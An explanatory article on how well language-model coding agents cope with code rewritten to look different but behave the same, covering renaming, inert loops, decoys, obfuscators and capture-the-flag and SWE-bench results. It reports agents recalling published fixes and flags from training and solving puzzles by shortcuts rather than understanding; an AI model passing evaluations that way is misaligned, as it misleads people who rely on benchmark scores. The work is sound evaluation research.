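# Robustness of language-model agents to renamed identifiers and to combined code transformations

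## Coding agents, surface cues and code rewritten to look different

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, run commands and edit code until it submits an answer. Programmers use coding agents to repair software, and security researchers use them to look for flaws in it. Both jobs seem to require understanding what a program does. One way to test that understanding is to rewrite a program so that it looks different but behaves exactly the same, then give the agent the same task again. An agent that relies on what the code does should do about as well on the rewritten program.

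The most common rewrites change the names in a program or insert code that does nothing. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) found that agents solved security puzzles almost as often after every name was changed, but much less often when several kinds of useless code were added together. Later experiments on software repair are only partly consistent with these results.

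### How an agent works on code

The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, its prompts and the limits on a run. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next step. The model has commands to search for file names and strings, view up to 100 lines of a file at a time, and replace a range of lines. A syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce syntax errors. *AutoCodeRover* offers structured searches over classes and methods, while *mini-SWE-agent* gives the model only a plain command line, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes in its survey of these designs.

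OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a bug report from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` caused a crash, because the program used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. An agent would typically search the project for `kernS`, open the file that defines it, and read the lines around the crash to find a path through the function that never sets `kern`. It would then edit those lines, run the user's example to check whether the crash was gone, and submit the change. The agent would find the right file by name, before reading any code. Yang and colleagues describe looking up the files, functions and classes mentioned in a bug report as a common strategy.

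Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 repair tasks, with and without an agent loop. Without the loop, a retrieval program picked the files that best matched the bug report, and the model wrote its fix in one go. It solved 1.3% of the tasks that way and 12.5% as an agent. Newer models have far exceeded both figures, but the gap gives an idea of how much the loop adds.

The loop could make an agent more or less robust to a rewrite. An agent that misreads a function can run it, see the wrong output and reconsider, which is why Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, expected agents to be more robust than models that answer once. *InterCode* (2023) similarly argues for interactive coding because a model that answers in one pass cannot catch an early error before it spreads. But an agent has to find the relevant code before it can understand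 it, and it usually searches by words. If a rewrite changes those words, the search may lead to the wrong code. Every file the agent opens by mistake also uses up part of its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write in one run.

An agent's scaffold can affect its performance as much as the model does. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on one set of 300 repair tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. A robustness measurement therefore applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold.

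### What names tell a reader

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function, class, module or file. Here are two lines from *Dynastic*, a puzzle that Honarvar and colleagues used, and below them the same two lines with other names:

```python
chi = to_identity_map(ch)
ech = from_identity_map(chi + i)

velto = brask(orn)
quim = dastel(velto + p)
```

The lines belong to a function called `encrypt`. One helper function turns a letter into a number from 0 to 25, the other turns a number back into a letter and wraps round after Z, and `i` is the letter's position in the message, counting from 0. So the first letter stays the same, the second moves one place along the alphabet, the third moves two, and ATTACK becomes AUVDGP. Python produces AUVDGP with either set of names, as long as the names are replaced consistently throughout the program.

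From the name `encrypt`, a reader can infer the function's purpose and the likely solution, which is to shift each letter back. Programmers choose names to inform, and most names in working code are accurate, so relying on them is sensible. But the language doesn't require a name to match what the code does. A variable called `total` may hold an average because somebody changed the calculation without renaming the variable. An agent that answers from the name will usually be right, but it will make mistakes in cases like this.

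A surface cue is a feature of how code looks that can hint at an answer but does not determine what the code does. Names are the clearest example. Others are comments, the order of functions in a file, and any phrasing the reader has seen before.

### Changing the code and comparing the results

To find out how much an agent depends on such cues, researchers need rewrites that change the cues but not the program's behaviour. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) define a semantics-preserving transformation by observable behaviour. For every input, the transformed program must return the same value or raise the same exception as the original, have the same side effects, and halt if and only if the original does. Nobody can try every input, so in practice they run a project's own tests before and after the change and compare the results test by test.

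Renaming identifiers consistently preserves a program's behaviour, as does swapping the two branches of an `if` statement while negating its condition. So does inserting inert code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect, such as a loop over an empty range. Because each step preserves behaviour, a series of them does too. Researchers can therefore apply combined transformations, meaning two or more kinds of rewrite on the same program, without changing the task.

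The comparison is a case of metamorphic testing, a method that Drăgoi traces to Chen and colleagues, who wanted to test programs without a reliable way to know the right output. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 to twelve decimal places, but a program that computes sines is wrong if it gives different values for 1.3 and π − 1.3. With a coding agent, the input is the program together with the task, and the agent is expected to succeed as often on the rewritten program as on the original.

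Requiring an agent to solve the rewritten versions of a task as often as the original is weaker than requiring identical results. The weaker requirement is needed because agents behave partly at random, and the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. One success on the original and one failure on a rewrite is therefore poor evidence that the rewrite caused the failure. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original of every task and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Even a drop from 16 successes to 13 on a single task could easily be luck, so the evidence has to come from many tasks together.

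### Puzzles and repairs

Most of the evidence about agents comes from two kinds of task. In both, the main measure is the solve rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. Papers also call it the success rate, resolve rate or Pass@1.

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from security competitions. The solver has to exploit a flaw planted in a program or system to recover a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (2024) gathers 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions, and *InterCode* also has a set. In one puzzle, *Dynastic*, the solver gets the encryption code and an encrypted message that contains the flag. Honarvar and colleagues gave their agents a command line, Python and a tool for submitting flags. A run succeeded if the agent submitted the right flag within three tries and 200,000 tokens. This scoring is unambiguous but gives no credit for partial progress. The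 puzzles also differ a great deal in how much reading they require. Some require a working attack on a cipher, while in others the solver only has to run the supplied file or replace a call to `exec`, which runs text as code, with a call to `print`.

Repository repair is closer to ordinary programming. SWE-bench, the best-known collection, takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests used to grade its repair. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the unrepaired code and must pass afterwards; for the SymPy bug, one of them checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed already and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. A repair counts only if it passes both sets. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected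 after software developers screened 1,699 of the originals for vague reports and unfair tests.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder collection with the same kind of scoring. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public, and the reference fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They also tell the agent the names of any new functions or classes that the tests expect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that shows why this matters. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair under any other name fails. Renaming identifiers in a repository raises the same problem, because the tests find the code by name.

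SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both have serious faults. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but less than five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. Flawed tests distort a before-and-after comparison less than a ranking of models, because the same flaws are present in both measurements. They still make the comparison less sensitive, because a task that no agent can pass cannot show a drop in performance.

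### Before agents: 2019 to 2023

Researchers were rewriting code to test neural networks well before coding agents existed. Those results are now dated because they come from much weaker models, which labelled or completed a short piece of code and could not run anything. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews studies, most of which tested such models on tasks like summarising a function or detecting a defect.

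Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, a network that reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name. Given a routine that sorts an array, it predicted `sort` with 98.5% confidence. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence. When they instead added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original routine, it predicted `escape`. They found these names by using the network's weights to calculate which replacement would change its output most. Renaming one variable this way overturned 94% of predictions that had been correct, while random names, with the same number of tries, overturned 66%. Adding one unused variable overturned 78% with a chosen name and 45% with a random one. The second attack is usually labelled dead code, but the inserted code was a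 single declaration that added little besides another name, so the result is little evidence about program structure.

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested code generation instead of labelling, which let them check answers by running the code. They applied more than 30 transformations to the descriptions, function names, syntax and layout in programming exercises. Under their strict scoring, a model got credit for an exercise only if it solved every altered version, with five random versions for each transformation. On one standard set of exercises, changes to function names cut the share solved by CodeGen-16B, among the stronger open models of the time, from 30.5% to 21.3%. Changes to the syntax of a half-written function cut it from 54.9% to 15.9%, a relative drop of 71%. Wang and colleagues concluded that models were most sensitive to syntax. However, their syntax group mixed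 inserted dead code and rewritten loops with three ways of renaming variables, so the result cannot separate the effect of names from the effect of structure.

### What a fall in the solve rate could mean

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on the original programs and 60% on the rewritten ones. The obvious explanation is that it relied on surface cues that the rewriting removed. If so, renaming identifiers alone should lower its success rate, even on code the model has never seen.

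The agent may instead have remembered the original code. Training data includes public puzzles and popular repositories, and a model that recalls a fix or the file it belongs in can skip much of the reading. Rewriting the code makes it harder to recognise. If memory explains the fall in performance, the fall should be large on well-known code and small on held-out tasks, which were created after the model was trained or released. Renaming alone cannot separate the effects of memory and surface cues, because a distinctive function name can both suggest what the function does and prompt the model to recall the solution.

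The agent may also understand the code well and do worse only because the rewritten program takes more work to analyze. Honarvar and colleagues inserted loops that never run, with conditions so complicated that it takes careful analysis to see that they are always false. These would slow down a human engineer too. An agent with a fixed token budget may run out before it finishes, even if it has made no mistakes, and a larger budget should then recover some of the lost performance. Renaming adds much less work because it leaves the program's structure unchanged, though a reader who no longer sees the name `encrypt` has to work out from the arithmetic what the code does.

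## How the transformations work and how they are checked

The function below uses the same cipher as *Dynastic*, in a shorter form that handles only capital letters.

```python
ALPHABET = 'ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ'

def encrypt(message):
    result = ''
    for i, letter in enumerate(message):
        position = ALPHABET.index(letter)
        result += ALPHABET[(position + i) % 26]
    return result
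```

`enumerate` pairs each letter with its position in the message, `index` finds the letter's position in the alphabet, and `% 26` wraps around after Z. A reader can use the informative names, the spelled-out alphabet, the familiar calls to Python's own functions, and the natural order of the steps to understand the code. The function is also short, so the reader doesn't have to search for the relevant lines.

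### Renaming and inert loops

Evolve-CTF, the tool that Honarvar and colleagues built to rewrite their puzzles, replaces the name of every variable, function and class in a Python file. It makes the new names by stringing programming words together, or from random characters in many scripts. In *Dynastic* it changed `encrypt` to `queue_de`. With names taken from that output, the short function becomes:

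```python
header_t = 'ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ'

def queue_de(char_ref):
    map_para = ''
    for external, public_e in enumerate(char_ref):
        allow_No = header_t.index(public_e)
        map_para += header_t[(allow_No + external) % 26]
    return map_para
```

The tool changes only names that the programmer chose, so the alphabet, `enumerate`, `index` and `% 26` stay the same, as do the order and length. Anyone who has seen a letter-shifting cipher will probably recognise this one.

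In larger programs, calls to outside libraries can reveal just as much. *Primary Knowledge*, another of the puzzles, uses RSA, a standard encryption method. After renaming and several kinds of insertion, its code still contains the library call `bytes_to_long` and the line `from secret import FLAG`. Searching for either one locates the relevant code directly.

An inert loop leaves the original names alone and adds material around them:

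```python
def encrypt(message):
    result = ''
    while ((ord(',') + ord('P')) * ord(str('G'))) % 2 != sum(range(10)) % 3:
        for letter in range(40):
            result = letter * 3 + 1
    for i, letter in enumerate(message):
        position = ALPHABET.index(letter)
        result += ALPHABET[(position + i) % 26]
    return result
```

Evolve-CTF generated the `while` condition for *Dynastic*. `ord` gives a character's number, which is 44 for the comma, 80 for P and 71 for G. The left side is the remainder when (44 + 80) × 71 = 8,804 is divided by 2, which is 0. The right side is the remainder when 45, the sum of the numbers from 0 to 9, is divided by 3, which is also 0. Because the two sides are equal, the condition is false and the loop never runs.

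A reader can establish this by doing the arithmetic or by running the condition in Python. Until then, the loop appears to overwrite `result`, the variable that holds the encrypted text. Evolve-CTF sometimes reuses the program's own names inside inserted loops to create this impression. All the original cues survive except length, because three of the nine lines now do nothing. Real insertions are much longer. In *Dynastic*, the tool put nine nested loops before the only line in one function's body.

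With both changes, the function looks like this:

```python
def queue_de(char_ref):
    map_para = ''
    while ((ord(',') + ord('P')) * ord(str('G'))) % 2 != sum(range(10)) % 3:
        for public_e in range(40):
            map_para = public_e * 3 + 1
    for external, public_e in enumerate(char_ref):
        allow_No = header_t.index(public_e)
        map_para += header_t[(allow_No + external) % 26]
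    return map_para
```

The alphabet, the calls and `% 26` are still there, and the working lines are still in order, but they are harder to tell from the padding. When only the names changed, all the arithmetic belonged to the cipher, but the loop now adds a second stretch of odd arithmetic. The original names would show which stretch matters, as they did when only the loop was new, but they have been replaced.

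### Branches, functions, comments and decoys

Evolve-CTF also inserts `if` statements whose conditions are always false, with random assignments inside. Elsewhere it wraps working code in a `try` block that catches errors the code never raises. The wrapped code still runs, so a reader cannot discard the whole block as useless.

The functions the tool inserts do nothing for the program. Some have parameters called `encrypt_` or `from_identity_map_`, one underscore away from the real names, so a plain text search for the real name also finds them. Python ignores comments, so they are the safest thing to add. The tool's comments contain fragments of other programming languages, random characters and false descriptions in English. It placed a comment about injecting attack code into memory above the line of *Dynastic* that turns a number back into a letter. Names, strings, calls and order remain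 after these insertions, but they become a smaller part of what the reader sees.

Evolve-CTF combines the four kinds by adding loops, branches, functions and comments, in that order. Each step works on the output of the one before, so a useless function can end up inside a useless loop. Each kind gets an equal, fixed number of insertions, which keeps the file about as long as one with a single kind, so if the combined version proves harder, length alone is unlikely to explain it. A puzzle can have no insertions, one of the four kinds or all four, with or without renaming and with or without the automatic obfuscation described below. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of each puzzle, including the original.

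In a repository, inserted code can also interfere with an agent's searches. Mahmud and colleagues used decoys, which are pieces of inert code containing a word the agent is likely to search for. A language model picks method names and strings from the bug report, and their tool plants them elsewhere in the project. For the SymPy report about `kernS`, it could add a method called `kernS` to an unrelated class, with its whole body under `if False`. It could also add a line such as `note = "kernS"` that nothing reads. The real function keeps its name, but a search for it now also returns false matches. Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files each decoy could reach, because agents often noticed heavier use and restored the original code.

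Splitting a string has the opposite effect on a search. `'ABCDEFGHIJKLM' + 'NOPQRSTUVWXYZ'` still evaluates to the full alphabet in Python, but a search for the whole string finds nothing.

### Rewritten control flow and reordered definitions

Other transformations change the working code itself. Control flow is the order in which a program runs its statements, and the same flow can usually be written in several ways. One of the 14 transformations that Mahmud and colleagues built replaces a `for` loop with a more explicit equivalent. In the cipher function, the loop would become:

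```python
pairs = iter(enumerate(message))
while True:
    try:
        i, letter = next(pairs)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    position = ALPHABET.index(letter)
    result += ALPHABET[(position + i) % 26]
```

The names, the alphabet and the calls stay the same, but the loop no longer has its familiar form. Other transformations swap the two sides of a comparison, put `not not` before a condition, or turn `if A and B` into one `if` inside another. If the original `if` has an `else` branch, the tool must copy that branch to both levels, because otherwise the program would do nothing when A is false.

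For each rewritten repository, the tool draws three of the 14 transformations at random. It also picks files at random, but always considers the ones that the reference fix changes. It rewrites 70% of the eligible places in each chosen file, so an agent sees both old and new forms of the same pattern in one file.

A language model can produce more varied rewrites than fixed rules. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the code around each bug in a substantially different form without fixing the bug. This can remove almost any local stylistic habit, but no rule guarantees that each rewrite preserves the code's behaviour.

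Reordering definitions changes less. Drăgoi shuffled the methods inside Java classes, where their order does not normally affect behaviour. His tool draws ten random orders and keeps the one with the largest total displacement, which is the sum of the places each method has moved. For example, reversing three methods scores 2 + 0 + 2 = 4.

Python runs a file from top to bottom, so a class that extends another class in the same file has to come after it. Chen and colleagues' tool records such dependencies as a graph and picks a random order that satisfies all of them. Reordering leaves every name, string and call unchanged, so it mainly affects a reader who remembers or expects a particular order.

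### Automatic obfuscators

Honarvar and colleagues also used PyObfuscator, an existing tool that makes Python code hard to read. At the setting they chose, it renames every identifier, deletes documentation, encrypts string constants and compresses the code. The new file imports a decompression function, uses it to unpack a long block of bytes, and passes the unpacked code to `exec`.

Searching this file for the alphabet, `index` or `% 26` would find nothing. Order and length are also hidden. Decompressing the file makes it searchable again, but the code inside is still hard to read because Python's own functions now have random names too. Obfuscation also disguises numbers. *Primary Knowledge* uses 65,537, a common choice in RSA. The obfuscated program builds the text `0o200001` from separate characters and converts it from base 8 to get 2 × 8⁵ + 1 = 65,537.

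PyObfuscator preserves the program's behaviour and leaves the puzzle's other files unchanged, including any encrypted message. An agent can still run the program without understanding it, which is enough to solve some of the puzzles. For the others, it has to undo the compression before it can read the code. A failure on an obfuscated puzzle is therefore weaker evidence about code comprehension than a failure on code the agent could read from the start. Evolve-CTF's own transformations need readable code, so it runs PyObfuscator last.

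### Renaming a whole repository

Renaming is fairly easy in a one-file puzzle because every use of a name is in that file. In a repository, the same word can refer to different things in different places. If a project defines its own function called `index`, replacing that word everywhere would also change `ALPHABET.index`, a built-in Python method, and the cipher would crash. A renaming tool has to work out which definition each use refers to, following the name through nested functions and imports from other files.

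Some names never appear in full in the code that creates them. Django, a Python framework for building websites, creates certain methods at run time and names them by inserting a data field's name into the pattern `get_%s_display`. A field called `status` gets a method called `get_status_display`. If a tool renames the field, the method's name changes too, and any code that uses the old method name breaks. Some Java frameworks similarly use class and variable names to find tables and columns in a database.

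The tests and the bug report contain names too. If a tool renamed `kernS` throughout SymPy but updated neither, the agent would be looking for a function that no longer existed, and even a correct repair would fail the tests. The experiment would then measure the damage to the task rather than how well the agent reads code.

Mahmud and colleagues avoid most of these problems by renaming very little. Their tool changes only local variables, replacing each with a synonym from a dictionary database or, failing that, with five random letters. It skips function names, parameters and loop variables. It also skips any variable that the function assigns more than once, passes to another function or sets to the result of a call. These rules are safe, but they would leave every name in the cipher function unchanged. `encrypt` is a function name, `message` is a parameter, `i` and `letter` are loop variables,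 `result` changes on every pass, `position` holds the result of a call, and `ALPHABET` is outside the function. An agent that copes with this kind of renaming may still depend on informative names, because most of them remain in the code.

Drăgoi's tool for Java, CodeCocoon, renames identifiers across files. It uses the renaming feature of the IntelliJ code editor, which tracks every use of a name. A language model suggests several plausible replacements for each name, and the tool takes the first that does not clash with an existing one. It does not rename classes that frameworks manage, methods with conventional names such as `toString`, or public methods that nothing in the project calls, since outside programs may depend on them. It still renamed about 900 identifiers per task.

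The hidden tests need a second renaming pass because a benchmark stores them as a patch, a list of lines to add or change, which contains the old names. CodeCocoon first renames the original project and saves every old name with its replacement. It then returns to the original project, applies the test patch, and repeats the renaming using the saved list. The difference between the two renamed projects is a new test patch with matching names. Finally, a language model uses the list to update the bug report.

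To save time and money, Drăgoi renamed identifiers only in the files that the reference fix changes and in their neighbours up to two steps away, so an agent could still come across familiar code elsewhere in the project.

Chen and colleagues' system, SchrodingerRepo, places a translator between the agent and the repository, so that the agent sees new names while the repository keeps its original ones. Before a run, the system collects the project's own names, leaving out those from Python or outside libraries. It splits each name into words and gives each word the same replacement everywhere. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` can become `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing `Query` then get `Ledger` as well. File and folder names change in the same way.

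If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet` and puts the new name into the results before the agent reads them. When the agent makes an edit, the translator changes the new names back to the real ones. It also puts the new names into the bug report and error messages. Because the program keeps its real names, the renaming cannot break Django's generated methods or the hidden tests.

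The risk now lies in the translation, so the translator leaves the command itself unchanged and translates only the parts that contain names or code. It also records the replacements it has shown the agent and reverses only those. Because the translator works on text, it could still miss a name that a script assembles from pieces while running. Chen and colleagues designed the system for agents that use a command line, and say that supporting tools such as those in code editors would need further work.

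These systems also produce different kinds of names. A synonym or a plausible suggestion keeps much of the original meaning, while random characters remove it. The name `LedgerSuite` may even mislead, since a ledger has little to do with a database query. So results from one kind of renaming may not apply to another.

### Checking that behaviour has not changed

Honarvar and colleagues check that each rewritten puzzle is still solvable by testing whether a known solution still recovers the flag. This check can miss damage to code that the solution doesn't run. For example, a solution that only decrypts the supplied message would succeed even if the rewrite had damaged the encryption code.

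To compare test results, Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations separately, at every eligible place, to three projects: SymPy, sqlfluff (a database-query checker) and xarray (a library for labelled arrays of numbers). They then ran 12,994 tests for SymPy, 10,060 for sqlfluff and 19,917 for xarray, and every test gave the same result as before.

They did not repeat this check for every repository in their experiment, reasoning that a series of safe transformations is also safe. That follows if each transformation is safe on any code. But the tests covered three projects in their original form, while the experiment included other projects and applied some transformations to code that earlier transformations had already changed.

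Tests can also miss a faulty rewrite. One of the 14 transformations swaps the two sides of an addition. In the cipher function, `position + i` can safely become `i + position`, because both are whole numbers. But the same line also adds a letter to the end of `result`, which is short for `result = result + new_letter`. Swapping those sides gives `result = new_letter + result`, which puts each new letter at the front. ATTACK would become PGDVUA instead of AUVDGP. A test that encrypts only the letter A would pass either way, as would one that checks only the length of the output.

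Python programs usually do not state whether a variable holds a number or a string, so a tool has to infer it. Mahmud and colleagues' tool swaps the two sides only when it can establish that the types make this safe.

Inert code can also break a program. Python treats a name as local to a function if the function assigns a value to it anywhere, even on a line that never runs. If a tool put `ALPHABET = 3` inside `encrypt`, under a condition that is always false, Python would ignore the real alphabet, look for a local variable that has no value yet, and crash. Honarvar and colleagues argue that an inserted loop can safely reuse the program's names because it never runs, but this is not always true in Python. Decoys carry a different risk, because a class that lists its own methods will list an added one too. Mahmud and colleagues' tool skips functions and classes that inspect themselves in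 such ways.

No program can check in every case whether two programs are equivalent. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953, which *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) cites. For any program P, we can write one program that runs P, discards its output and prints 1, and another that just prints 1. These two behave alike only if P eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Some rewrites can still be proved safe, such as renaming a local variable in a simple function.

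Hooda and colleagues had language models invent 20 transformations and write the code to apply them, then tried each on 1,000 Python programs. The number of programs that were changed and still passed their tests ranged from 11 to 840, depending on the transformation. The other programs include some that the transformation broke and some that it left unchanged.

In a repair task, the rewrite must also leave the bug in place. A model that restates faulty code may fix it by accident, leaving the agent nothing to repair. Chen and colleagues keep a version of their reordered and restated code only if the tests that passed before still pass and the tests for the bug still fail. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random samples of each kind of transformation.

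This check is weakest around the bug itself. The tests for the bug fail before the rewrite and must still fail after it, so they cannot reveal a second mistake in the same code. If the rewrite introduces a mistake that no other test detects, it will pass the check, and the agent will have to repair two bugs when the bug report describes only one.

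## The capture-the-flag experiment that compared renaming with combined transformations

Honarvar and colleagues tested renaming, inserted code and automatic obfuscation on the same 16 puzzles. Agents solved the original puzzles in 98.0% of runs and the renamed ones in 97.3%. The rate fell to 64.0% when loops, branches, functions and comments were all added together.

### The puzzles and the agents

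The experiment needed puzzles that models could already solve, because making an unsolvable puzzle harder would reveal little. Honarvar and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, on the Python puzzles in Cybench and InterCode. The models reliably solved 2 of the 18 from Cybench and 19 of the 20 from InterCode, and almost never solved the others. The team then excluded five of the InterCode puzzles, either because deliberate syntax errors kept the tool from parsing them or because they lacked a working solution to check the rewrites against.

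That left 16 puzzles, two from Cybench (*Dynastic* and *Primary Knowledge*) and 14 from InterCode, whose material comes from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. In three, the agent has to write decryption code. In ten, it has to change the program or work out an answer from it, for example by removing a call that ends the program early or by getting past a password check. In the last three, it only has to run a file.

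Solving the puzzle *Primary Knowledge* depends heavily on mathematics as well as on reading the code. The agent gets the encryption program and a file with three numbers, n, e and c. RSA turns the message into a number m and computes c as the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n. Normally n is the product of two large secret primes, and undoing the calculation without them is impractical. But this program multiplies `2**0` primes, and 2⁰ is 1, so n is itself prime. The agent can then find a number d such that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by n − 1, and the remainder of cᵈ divided by n is the message. With n = 11, e = 3 and m = 4, c is 9, because 4³ = 64 = 5 × 11 + 9. A suitable d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 = 2 × 10 + 1, and 9⁷ divided by 11 leaves remainder 4, the original message.

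An agent can discover the flaw by reading the line with `2**0` or by testing whether n is prime. The test works no matter how heavily the tool has rewritten the program, because n is in a separate file that the tool does not change.

The agents used nine models, all released between June and December 2025, at their default settings. Four also ran at a high reasoning setting, which makes a model write out more of its thinking before it acts, making 13 configurations. All ran in Inspect, a scaffold from the UK's AI Security Institute, with the same three tries and 200,000 tokens. InterCode puzzles also had a limit of 50 messages.

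### Solve rates

Each configuration ran five times on every version of every puzzle. With 16 puzzles and 13 configurations, that makes 1,040 runs for each entry in the table and 24,960 across all 24 versions. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| What the tool added | Original names | Renamed first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% (96.7–99.3) | 97.3% (95.8–98.9) |
| Comments | 97.0% (95.1–98.9) | 96.1% (94.1–98.1) |
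| Inert branches | 95.1% (93.0–97.2) | 91.0% (88.0–93.9) |
| Inert functions | 94.3% (91.9–96.8) | 89.4% (86.2–92.7) |
| Inert loops | 88.5% (85.4–91.5) | 81.2% (76.9–85.4) |
| All four combined | 64.0% (58.9–69.2) | 55.7% (50.3–61.1) |
| Obfuscator only | 28.4% (22.8–33.9) | 27.1% (21.7–32.6) |

Comments lowered the agents' solve rate by about one percentage point, even though some of the comments described the code falsely. Loops lowered it by 9.5 points, the most of any single kind of transformation.

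The combined version lowered the success rate by 34 points, although it is about as long as a version with a single kind of insertion. It has fewer loops than the loops-only version, and a quarter of its insertions are comments, which did almost no harm on their own. Honarvar and colleagues describe the effect as greater than the sum of its parts, but that depends on how the separate losses are added up. The 64.0% success rate also depends on the token budget, because nearly all failed runs ended when the agent ran out of tokens.

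PyObfuscator lowered solve rates more than any other transformation. The 12 versions that ended with it had solve rates between 22.9% and 28.8%, with overlapping intervals, so the transformations applied before it made little difference.

The intervals are about twice as wide as they would be for 1,040 independent runs. At a rate of 64.0%, the reported margin is just over 5 points instead of about 2.5. The wider margin makes sense because a configuration that solves a version once will usually solve it again, so five repeats provide little more information than one. But the intervals appear to treat the 16 puzzles as fixed. A different 16 could produce quite different averages, especially for the combined version.

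### Which effects the versions can separate

The 24 versions form a tree. The original puzzle is the root, and every other version adds one transformation to an earlier one. Every insertion appears both with the original names and with new ones, which helps isolate the effect of names. In the clean programs, renaming lowered performance by 0.7 points. Allowing for chance, the true loss could be zero and is unlikely to be more than about 3 points. The loss was 0.9 points in programs with added comments, 4.1 with branches, 4.9 with functions, 7.3 with loops and 8.3 with all four.

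The last of these gaps is rather uncertain. If we treat the two rates as independent estimates, its 90% interval is about 1 to 16 points. But the gaps for branches, functions and loops are also larger than chance would easily produce, and they go in the same direction. Honarvar and colleagues present their results as contradicting the hypothesis that meaningful names help models reason about code. That is a fair reading of the results for the clean programs, but in the cluttered ones the original names seem to have helped, perhaps because the agent could use them to tell which lines belonged to the puzzle.

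The tree has no version that combines only two or three kinds of insertion, so it cannot show whether loops and functions together would cause most of the drop in performance, or whether comments matter once the other insertions are present. The tool also adds the four kinds in only one order.

The experiment also counts two kinds of renaming as one transformation, one using names made of programming words and the other using names made of random characters. If one kind did more harm than the other, the average would hide the difference.

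The rewriting tool also introduces chance, because it picks at random what to insert and where. The experiment used one copy of each version of a puzzle, so all 65 runs on a version, five for each configuration, faced the same insertions. An unusually confusing placement would lower the result for every model, and more runs on the same copy would not correct for it.

### Three puzzles that require no reading

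Three of the InterCode puzzles are solved by running the supplied program, sometimes with a password or a file as input, and their instructions suggest doing so. Rewriting the program cannot make this harder as long as it still runs. Nearly every model solved all 24 versions of all three, often without trying to undo the obfuscation. Honarvar and colleagues recommend leaving these puzzles out of future evaluations.

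They are in the averages above, however, and make the transformations look milder than they were. We can estimate the rates for the other 13 by assuming that agents always solved these three. A rate of 64.0% over 16 puzzles is equivalent to solving 10.24 of them. Subtracting 3 leaves 7.24 out of 13, or about 56%. The same calculation gives the following estimates:

| Version | All 16 puzzles | The other 13, estimated |
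|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 98% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 97% |
| Inert loops | 88.5% | 86% |
| All four combined | 64.0% | 56% |
| Renamed, then all four | 55.7% | 45% |
| Obfuscator only | 28.4% | 12% |

Renaming alone still did almost no harm. But with renaming and all four insertions combined, agents failed more often than they succeeded on the puzzles that required reading. Across the 12 obfuscated versions, nearly three-quarters of the successes came from the three puzzles that required no reading.

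Even the 13 remaining tasks overlap. In five of them, the goal is to find the password in a check written into the program or to remove the check. A transformation that happens to hide password checks well would therefore affect more than a third of the remaining evidence.

Capturing a flag does not prove that the agent understood the code. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of newer agents on unmodified puzzles, including those in InterCode and Cybench, to see how each flag first appeared. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the median model, 64% of the flags captured on InterCode and 62% of those on Cybench came after an attack visible in the log.

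Across the four collections Milner and colleagues examined, 127 flags appeared only in an agent's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of these and recalled 9 from training. Still, any shortcut that survives a rewrite of the code will keep the solve rate up. The most extreme examples are the three puzzles that can be solved just by running them.

### Differences between models and reasoning settings

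To compare models, Honarvar and colleagues counted how many of five runs each configuration solved on each version of each puzzle, then compared that count with those of the other 12 configurations. A configuration earned one point for a higher count, half a point for an equal one and nothing for a lower one. Its score is the average over all comparisons, so a configuration that tied every time would get 50%. The table gives the scores with 90% confidence intervals.

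| Model | Default setting | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% (58.5–62.2) | 56.1% (54.4–57.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% (52.8–56.4) | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.2% (48.6–51.9) | Excluded |
| Grok 4 | 50.1% (48.4–51.9) | Not available |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% (47.2–50.5) | 47.6% (45.9–49.3) |
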